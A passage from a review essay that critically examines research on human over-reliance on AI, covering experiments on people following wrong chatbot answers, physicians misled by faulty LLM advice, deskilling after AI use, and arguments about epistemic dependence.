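People who consult a chatbot aren't a random sample either. In Study 2, those who used it at least twice trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less than those who hardly used it, so comparing the two groups can't show the chatbot's effect. The main accuracy figures in Study 1 avoid this problem because Shaw and Nave assigned access at random and included everyone who had it. The people who asked for help there don't seem to have been much weaker than average. Their results with the accurate chatbot imply that, on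 their own, they would have correctly answered about 46% of the questions they asked it about, almost the same share as the group without AI.

The experiments show that a chatbot can talk people out of right answers, and a loss of 14 in every 100 is substantial. If the chatbot's errors had been less tempting, people might have rejected more of them, or they might have made mistakes they would never have made alone. We can't tell which from these questions.

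### Whether surrender is something new

Shaw and Nave classify the answers people gave after consulting a chatbot that was wrong. They call it surrender when people followed the chatbot, and offloading when people rejected its answer and answered correctly. Surrender accounted for 73.2% of the answers and offloading for 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong. With rewards and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9%.

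This measure doesn't fit the definitions well. Suppose Anna works out that the ball costs 10 cents, asks the chatbot to make sure, and gets the same answer. She counts as having surrendered, although she did her own thinking first. Ben reads the chatbot's explanation twice, tries to find a flaw and fails, and he counts too. Someone who copies a right answer without reading the question has surrendered completely but doesn't appear in the figures. A person who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the problem alone hasn't offloaded much.

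Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from automation bias because automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas a person who surrenders stops deliberating altogether. The distinction makes sense, since a pilot who follows a faulty warning may have thought hard about whether to believe it or the other instruments. But the experiments recorded whether people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, and acting on an aid's wrong advice is already one of the two kinds of error that make up automation bias.

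One purpose of Study 3 was to distinguish surrender from a simple rule of thumb that AI is usually right. Feedback that exposed the chatbot's mistakes should have weakened such a rule, and people did reject wrong advice about twice as often. Many still followed the wrong advice, but this doesn't show that they had stopped thinking. Someone who has used ChatGPT for years without much trouble has some reason to keep trusting it after three or four mistakes.

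People may also respond to AI advice much as they respond to any advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Shaw argues that an AI differs from a human expert because it is available at any time on any subject and rarely expresses doubt. People could therefore surrender far more often than before, even if the process is the same as taking a confident friend's word.

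Critics of the theory have so far attacked its structure more than its data. Ganapini and colleagues, for example, prefer to describe AI as a layer that shapes information before a person starts thinking. But the data can't show which theory is better, because almost any theory on which people take advice predicts that they will do well when the advice is good and badly when it is bad. A better test would measure what people do before they answer. Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to give shorter justifications for their answers. Anna and Ben could each explain how they got 10 cents, whereas someone who had copied the answer could only repeat what the chatbot wrote.

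### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found a similar pattern in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that were unlikely to appear in language models' training data, and the model they used was almost always wrong.

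In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with wrong AI answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was as large when the advice appeared on the screen automatically, as summaries do in some search engines. With no money at stake, people in that experiment declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% when its answer was displayed.

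Financial incentives helped a little. In one version, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people before every question that they would gain 10 cents for a right answer, lose 10 cents for a wrong one and keep what they had if they declined to answer. People with AI then declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and asked for advice on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. They also got more answers right, 16% instead of 11%, but people without AI got about 27% right.

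Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was too bad for the results to be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This goes too far, because participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone who trusted one of them with an ordinary question about a film would usually do well. The experiments better support a narrower but still worrying conclusion, that when an AI offers an answer, people almost stop considering whether anyone involved knows it.

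### Confidence in AI-assisted answers

A person who accepts a wrong answer may still check it later or warn a colleague if they remain unsure of it, but probably won't if they feel certain. How people judge the work they have done with an AI therefore matters.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people rated their confidence in their answers at 65.3 out of 100 without AI and 77.0 with it, a rise of 11.7 points. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because accuracy also rose by 5.5 points on average, even though the chatbot was often wrong. If we read the ratings as percentages of correct answers, people already overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot, and by about 26 with it.

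In Study 3, people rated their confidence in each answer separately. On average, their confidence was 4.7 points higher with the chatbot than without it, and their accuracy rose by a similar amount, about 3.4 points. But they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, even though their accuracy in the two cases differed by more than 36 points. Answers that people rated ten points higher had 22% better odds of being right, so confidence was somewhat informative, but it was a poor guide to which of the chatbot's answers needed checking.

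Marcoccia and colleagues found a much larger gap. In their second study, without money at stake, people working alone got 28% of the questions right and reported an average confidence of 29.6, close to their accuracy. People who could consult the AI got 10% right and reported an average confidence of 75.9. Paying for accuracy raised the accuracy of people with the AI to 17% but hardly changed their confidence, which averaged 73.5.

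The size of this gap depends on which questions the experiment asks. Someone who believes a chatbot is right three times out of four will look very overconfident in an experiment where it is almost always wrong, even if the belief is accurate for everyday questions. A fair estimate of how much people overrate their AI-assisted work would need questions on which the AI makes mistakes about as often as it does in normal use.

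### Doctors given faulty advice

People may care little about their answers to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Doctors have more knowledge and usually more at stake, and some have training in how AI goes wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

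Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups received good advice on the three cases without errors. If they did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that had one.

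The errors almost certainly caused the difference, because the researchers assigned them at random. Yet the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The 73.3% isn't directly comparable with the 74% that US physicians scored without AI in the 2024 trial of GPT-4, because the doctors and cases were different. The course may also have helped, since every participant had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. But the trial does show that faulty AI advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

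In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

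The physicians also judged whether each source really supported the model's answer. Chanda and colleagues combined these judgements with the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues devised:

| | No source seemed to support the answer | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

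Paying attention to the sources was reasonable. When most of the physicians who rated a question agreed that at least one source supported the answer, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a right diagnosis or treatment in 15 of 23 cases. This is a harder problem than carelessness because these physicians had looked at the evidence and found it convincing.

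The lower row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supporting sources at random. Physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously, in which case the sources didn't cause the switch. Everyone also answered alone first, so part of the overall improvement might come from seeing the question twice. But that can't explain why the physicians gave up right answers much more often when the sources seemed convincing.

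Results from working clinics can look more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessments before seeing patients. A program did little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had received nothing. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but it would not reveal a usually careful doctor who accepted one dangerous mistake, because that doctor's notes would look much like everyone else's.

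### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to measure how often over-reliance leads to reported harm. They took 1,339 reports from the public AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025, and used three language models to classify whether people had relied on an AI without adequate checking or supervision, based on each incident's title and description. They counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models flagged. The number per year has grown as AI has spread, while the share has stayed fairly steady. The count includes every kind of AI, and most of the older cases don't involve chatbots.

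One of the researchers then classified 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on 78. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which Ibrahim and colleagues call moderate. The researcher judged that about 30% of the incidents the models had labelled as over-reliance didn't qualify.

The true number could still be higher than 147. The published results of the check imply that the models missed 11 cases of over-reliance among the 63 incidents they rejected. If they missed the same share of all the incidents they rejected, the database would contain roughly 300 cases. That estimate is shaky, because Ibrahim and colleagues also say they drew 50 incidents from each group, which doesn't match the 63 rejections. The researchers recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

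Even a perfect count of the reports couldn't show how common over-reliance is. A court brief with six invented decisions makes the news, but a manager who accepts a chatbot's wrong total for a price quote may never notice the error. The database also doesn't record how often people used an AI without harm, so a rise in reports from one year to the next may only mean that more people were using AI.

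## Dependence over time and the loss of unaided ability

Dependence can stay hidden for as long as the AI is available, whereas the harm from accepting a wrong answer may appear the same day. To detect dependence, researchers have to take the AI away and compare its former users with similar people who never had it.

### What people lose when the AI stops

When the AI in the running example goes down, the doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 62%, while the colleague who never used it remains 70% accurate. Of the doctor's 18-point drop, ten points come from losing the AI's help and eight from dependence.

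If W is the score with the AI, A the same person's score without it, and N the score of a comparable person who never used it, then

W − A = (W − N) + (N − A).

Only N − A measures dependence, and it can be negative. If the doctor had learned from the AI and scored 74% without it, her results would still fall six points when the system failed, but she would score four points higher than if she had never used it.

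A large drop in performance when people lose access to AI is weak evidence that their unaided ability has declined. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes earlier research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background who did data science with AI. Wiles and colleagues called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' extra ability vanished when they lost access to it. Those consultants may have been no worse at data science than before they used AI.

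People can become dependent by losing a skill, by never acquiring it, or by giving up sooner. Each takes a different comparison to detect:

| What happens | What researchers have to compare | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on removal | The same people with and without the AI | The doctor is right 80% of the time with the AI and 62% without it |
| Deskilling | Skilled people before and after using the AI, alongside colleagues who never used it | The doctor falls from 70% to 62%, the colleague stays at 70% |
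| Never acquiring the skill | Learners who had the AI and learners who didn't | A trainee reaches 62% instead of 70% |
| Giving up sooner | How often, or how early, users and non-users abandon a task | The doctor stops trying with difficult patients |

A study that only tested trainees before and after would miss the problem, because a trainee who rises from 50% to 62% has improved. Giving up can also look like a loss of skill. Suppose the doctor is still right about 70% of the patients she tries to diagnose, but now refers ten in every 100 to a specialist without trying. She makes 63 correct diagnoses per 100 patients instead of 70, although her diagnostic skill hasn't changed.

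Poor performance without an AI also has to last to count as dependence. Someone who does badly for ten minutes after losing the AI and then recovers was only out of practice or annoyed. Most experiments end too soon to show whether people recover.

### Bainbridge's irony

The classic argument for expecting deskilling predates these experiments. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge considered industrial plants in which a machine controls the process while a human operator monitors it and takes over if something goes wrong. Operators keep their skill by controlling the process, and automation removes that practice. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore be a beginner again when they have to take over. They also need more skill then than routine work required, because the machine usually fails when conditions are unusual.

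Bainbridge noticed that the operators of her time had mostly learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would never have done. A company could therefore automate a plant, find that its staff coped well with failures, and discover the loss of skill only when those people retired.

Better automation worsens the loss of unaided ability in one respect, by giving operators less practice. An operator who has to take over once a year instead of once a week gets one chance a year to practise instead of 52. The rarer failures do less damage in total, but the operator is less ready for each of them.

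The argument applies wherever people still have to check the machine's work or take it over. A programmer who supervises a coding agent needs to be able to read code and find its faults. Programmers have traditionally learned to do this by writing code and making mistakes. The argument doesn't predict how fast people lose a skill, or whether using a chatbot for 15 minutes has any effect on it.

### Fractions after the AI has gone

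*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), tested short exposures to AI help in three experiments with 1,222 people in the US. Participants in the first experiment solved problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

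Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and a better design, then tried it with reading comprehension. The table gives the results for the final three problems, which nobody had AI for:

| Experiment | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
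| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

An earlier version of the paper gave 73% instead of 74%. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the experiments in the first and last rows but not in the repeat, which was the largest of the three.

The first result is the most dramatic and the least reliable. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If weak participants were equally common in both groups, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group. In the extreme case where all 44 scored zero on the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, and the AI would have made no difference.

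In the repeat, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave people without AI a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, so both groups had to adjust to a change on the screen. The gap shrank from 17 points to six. On three problems, six points amounts to one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. That loss is small, but it appeared after only 15 minutes with the AI.

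The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. But people chose how to use the AI. The few who had access to it but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group without access. Those two groups had done much the same work, so the people who chose not to use the AI were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined, although the groups' scores on the short initial test did not differ significantly.

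Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After an AI has solved several problems in seconds, doing one by hand may feel slower. People who never struggle with a problem may also never find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Lack of practice could account for much of the lower solve rate, since the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had copied the AI's answers.

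Participants earned the same amount however they performed. One criticism, quoted in the comments on Glessmer's teaching-blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, is that this gave them good reason to hurry and little reason to think. Flat pay can't explain why the groups differed, since both received it, but it does make skipping a fraction problem weak evidence of how long a student would persist before an exam or a nurse would persist with a patient waiting.

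In the October 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues are more careful than in earlier ones. They no longer describe the work as the first large-scale causal evidence, and they warn against reading the results as broad evidence that AI lowers persistence on all tasks. They also add a check on the repeated experiment. Among people who had solved every problem in the initial test, former AI users solved 78% of the final problems, while the others solved 85%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. The experiments therefore can't show lasting dependence, although they compared AI users with the right group.

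### Learning something new with an AI

People who copy an AI's answers to fraction problems are not practising a skill they once learned. Shen and Tamkin studied people who had yet to learn the skill being tested. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

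The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it. They weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI did not. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, because debugging is the skill a person needs most when supervising an AI that writes code.

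Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
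| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Two programmers who let the AI write their code got the best scores, apparently because they then asked it questions until they understood the code. Two people are too few to establish much, and people who ask follow-up questions may be better learners anyway. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their errors were the slowest and knew the least, but they may have turned to it because they were already confused.

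The programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether those with AI would have caught up within a week of using Trio. In its pilot studies on one recruitment platform, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI, so some of their "unaided" answers may have involved it.

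School and university trials come closer to measuring a lasting loss. Ei Study's *When AI Helps Performance but Weakens Learning* (2026) describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics under three conditions, one of them using a standard chat interface based on GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, practising with GPT-4 made students' later unaided work worse, but a version of the same model that guided students through the problems avoided part of the harm.

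*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Barcaui with undergraduates. Students who studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on a test weeks later, which Barcaui attributes to their skipping the self-quizzing and note-taking that fix knowledge in memory. Because the test came weeks later, the disruption of suddenly losing the AI can't explain the result. The students failed to acquire the knowledge in the first place, rather than losing knowledge they once had.

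### A button that reveals the best move

The longest of these experiments lasted three months. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 chess club members to train on an app against a chess engine. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted every student at important moments without indicating the right move, then gave feedback after the student moved. Half of the students could also press a button to see the best move whenever they wanted.

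Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for students who had it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, tests several weeks after the training still showed a difference. This is unusually good evidence that a small feature can change how much people learn over months.

Both groups in the chess study had AI help and both improved, so the study isn't evidence that AI made anyone worse at chess. Glessmer adds that both groups learned more than club members who had no access to the app, although those members may also have been less keen to train. Students with the button learned less than they could have with a better design, but judging by the comparison with people who never had the AI, they don't seem to have been dependent on it.

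Some of the gap probably comes from how much the students played. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, reports that students with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, still far above 30%, so these students must also have learned less from each game. The losses came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Asking about very easy or hopelessly hard positions made little difference, presumably because students would have learned little from them anyway.

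The students understood what was happening, and one told the researchers that the button wouldn't win games against humans later. Yet requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Having the button hurt students less if they had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but it hurt stronger players no less than beginners.

When the researchers asked students who had the button what kind of training they would choose in future, the most popular answer, chosen by 40%, was training without tips. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents an economic model in which this choice makes sense. An extra option normally can't make a person worse off, because they can ignore it. But if the option is tempting and resisting it takes effort, access to an AI can make a junior researcher worse off even if they never use it. The model also allows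 the opposite result, in which AI leads the researcher to acquire more skill, so experiments have to determine which result occurs.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

All of these people were learning or relearning something. The best-known study of deskilling among experts is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from before and after the doctors had got used to having it.

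Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

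The decline is worrying, but the study had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it can't show whether the decline would have happened anyway. Other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the intestine.

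With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the AI made up for only half of the ability the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the examinations had become more rushed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same.

Even if the AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, three months of occasional AI use probably didn't erase decades of skill. Their explanation is that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. That is more like giving up sooner than forgetting how to see an adenoma, and it might be much easier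 to reverse.

In a letter of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign explanation. Doctors whose AI detects growths may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the intestine, which would only be a problem when the AI was off. Nobody measured where these doctors were looking. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors point to aviation, where heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. They add that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, and that trials must still determine whether the effect is real.

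### Brain recordings, surveys and contest records

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record students' brain activity. Choudhuri and colleagues report that students who wrote with AI showed less activity in networks associated with creativity and cognitive control, remembered less of what they had written, and felt less ownership of it.

Liu and colleagues list this study among those limited by small samples. A more basic problem is that the recordings are hard to interpret. A person who hands over part of a task should be expected to do less mental work during it, just as someone using a calculator does less arithmetic. Forgetting an essay that an AI partly wrote isn't surprising either. Neither finding shows brain damage or a lasting loss of ability. Showing such harm would require having enough former users write later essays without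 AI and comparing them with people who had never used it.

Surveys can reach many people who use AI in their ordinary work, but they can't establish cause and effect. Choudhuri and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues found less critical thinking among knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI. Shen and Tamkin report that Gerlich found frequent AI users had weaker critical thinking and offloaded more mental work. They note that both surveys are observational.

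Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted and routinely used AI reported that they reflected less, felt less need to understand, and thought less critically about their coursework. Unexpectedly, the pattern was stronger among students who were confident with computers, comfortable with risk and keen on technology, and experience with AI didn't protect against it.

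The researchers interpret this with a statistical model in which trust leads to routine use, and routine use weakens habits of thought. The model estimates the strength of each link assuming that direction, but a survey at a single point in time can't confirm it. Students who never enjoyed working things out may use AI more. Students with evening jobs might also have less time, and so both use AI more and reflect less. Either pattern could produce the same association even if AI had no effect on anyone. The students also rated their own habits, and they may have judged them more harshly after answering a page of questions about using AI.

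*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses practice records rather than self-reports to follow 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a stronger pattern linked to AI use in these records was associated with slower growth in skill. There was no such association among users on the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among people who reached the ICPC after AI became common, those whose practice had shifted more towards the pattern tended to do better when working without AI.

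The paper suggests that some programmers use AI to replace practice and others to add to it, and that contests that forbid AI select for the second group. This is plausible, so the elite programmers don't prove that AI is harmless to talented people, since those it held back may never have qualified. Similarly, AI may not have caused the slower growth of ordinary users, because people who were already losing interest in programming may have started to lean on it.

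Experiments can measure what people learn, but only among a few hundred or a thousand people at a time. Companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what any of them can do alone. The available data therefore track how people use existing skills much better than whether they are forming new ones, a problem that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the "stock-formation gap". The paper points out that if AI were eroding learning at scale, nobody would be well placed to notice, though it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

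### When tutoring helps

AI has also improved learning in some trials, and one trial seems to contradict the chess study. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, students who could use an AI tutor freely while studying learned more than students whose access was restricted. The restricted group sent bursts of questions as soon as the tutor became available, which seems to have interrupted their studying. The unrestricted group gradually worked the tutor into their reading, asking shorter and more frequent questions as they came to understand the material.

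The results probably differ because of what the help replaced. In chess, the skill is choosing a move, and pressing the button did that for the player. A student who asks a tutor to explain a paragraph still has to read the text and connect its ideas, and the tutor in this trial didn't replace the students' reading. If it had written a summary that students memorised instead, free access might have worked as badly as the chess button did. Copying a fraction or having an AI write the code for an unfamiliar library is closer to pressing the button, while asking for a hint or an explanation of a concept is closer to asking about a paragraph.

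When learners turn to AI also matters. Choudhuri and colleagues report that in their earlier research, software engineering students benefited from using AI after they had tried by themselves and got stuck, but struggled when they used it before learning the basics. A learner who has already tried knows which step is missing and can recognise an explanation that supplies it.

In another trial, the AI chose problems for students instead of helping to solve them. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes a five-month online Python course in which some students received problems adapted to their level and others received a fixed sequence. The first group did better on the final exam. Angel Chung, who invented the tutor, equated the difference to six to nine months of extra schooling but said this was "not a perfect estimate". The students still had to solve the problems, and keeping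 each one near the limit of a student's ability would, if anything, have increased the productive struggle that the chess button removed.

The trials also made different comparisons. Bastani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin each had a group without AI, so their results bear directly on dependence. The chess, reading and Python trials compared one design with another, which doesn't show whether students did better or worse than they would have without a tutor. The chess app with the button, for example, apparently helped students less than the other design did, but still more than having no tutor.

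Free access to the reading tutor mainly helped students who knew little about the subject and those less prone to procrastination and distraction. A school that gives everyone the same tutor may therefore raise its average score while some students learn less than they would have without it. The school could detect this only by testing students without the tutor and reporting results separately for different groups of students.

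## Arguments over whether dependence on AI is harmful

Losing an ability isn't always a misfortune. Most people who own a washing machine would do a poor job of washing sheets by hand, and few of them mind. To show that dependence on AI is worse, a critic needs an argument like this one:

1. Regular use of AI weakens people's unaided ability.
2. People need that ability to check the AI or to manage without it.
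3. The AI will be wrong, absent or working for someone else's ends often enough to matter.
4. Dependence on AI is therefore harmful.

The evidence that using AI weakens ability is strongest for learners who have an AI do the task they are trying to learn. There is little such evidence for experienced people, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking do not show that anyone's skill declined.

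Even if all three premises are true, whether dependence is harmful depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the AI in the running example is down for 15 days a year. The dependent doctor is right 80% of the time with the AI and 62% without it, an average of 79.3% over the year. A colleague who never used the AI averages 70%, so the dependent doctor's patients are much better off. But a doctor who used the AI and kept the old skill would average 79.6%. In this case, using the AI helped patients overall, and the dependence did a small, perhaps avoidable, amount of harm. The harm would be greater if the 15 days fell during an epidemic.

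### Trusting what one can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that these beliefs are rational if he has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for them. A patient who reads a little and diagnoses herself will usually do worse than one who defers to a doctor. Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

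Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. If anyone knows the result, then either people can know things without having the evidence, or the group knows it rather than any individual member.

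The running example supports Hardwig. If the doctor lost the ability to judge diagnoses, realised this and always followed the AI, she would be right 85% of the time instead of 80%, so an individual user doesn't always need to be able to check the AI's answers.

But Hardwig's argument has conditions. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and no one has it when a chatbot invents a court decision. A layperson may also refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest. Hardwig observes that bias matters less among peers, who can test each other's arguments and will discover the bias. A patient who can't assess an AI's diagnosis therefore has more reason than a doctor to ask who built the AI and what they gain from it.

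The patient also needs a reason to think the AI is reliable, such as its record on similar cases. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on each other in this way but rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence. On either view, someone who can tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one has to compile the record. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts. The claim that people need unaided ability is therefore much more plausible for a profession than for each of its members. Most doctors could defer to the AI on most days if enough of them kept the skill to test it.

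### One skill or many

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and make them seem wise when they are not. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that printing, the telephone and the internet provoked similar fears. They think this history should make people less confident in the next such warning, though it doesn't prove the warning false.

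Calculators are the best-studied case. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is weaker evidence because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers.

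Ibrahim and colleagues reply that language models are not comparable to calculators. People who rely on a calculator lose one narrow skill, and the calculator is almost always right, with rare errors that usually do little damage. Language models may weaken critical reasoning, writing and judgement together, and they are not yet reliable across all the tasks that require these abilities. Forgetting long division doesn't stop people from judging whether to trust a calculator, but weakened judgement may lead them to misjudge the AI and also keep them from noticing the decline.

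This is the best reason to think AI is different, but it depends on judgement weakening as a whole. The experiments on lost ability mostly tested people on the kind of task they had just done with AI, such as fractions or chess. They did not test whether copying answers to fraction problems makes someone worse at spotting a misleading advertisement. Research on pilots gives the reply some support. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those abilities are closer to judgement, though they are still specific to flying.

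Gutoreva and colleagues also think AI differs from earlier tools, because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends, while a notebook or calculator supports one function. But they think the danger is unstructured delegation rather than the loss of skill itself. A student who asks a chatbot to criticize her essay and then answers the objections herself is also using it for evaluation, but she may well get better at arguing.

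### What rising reliability changes

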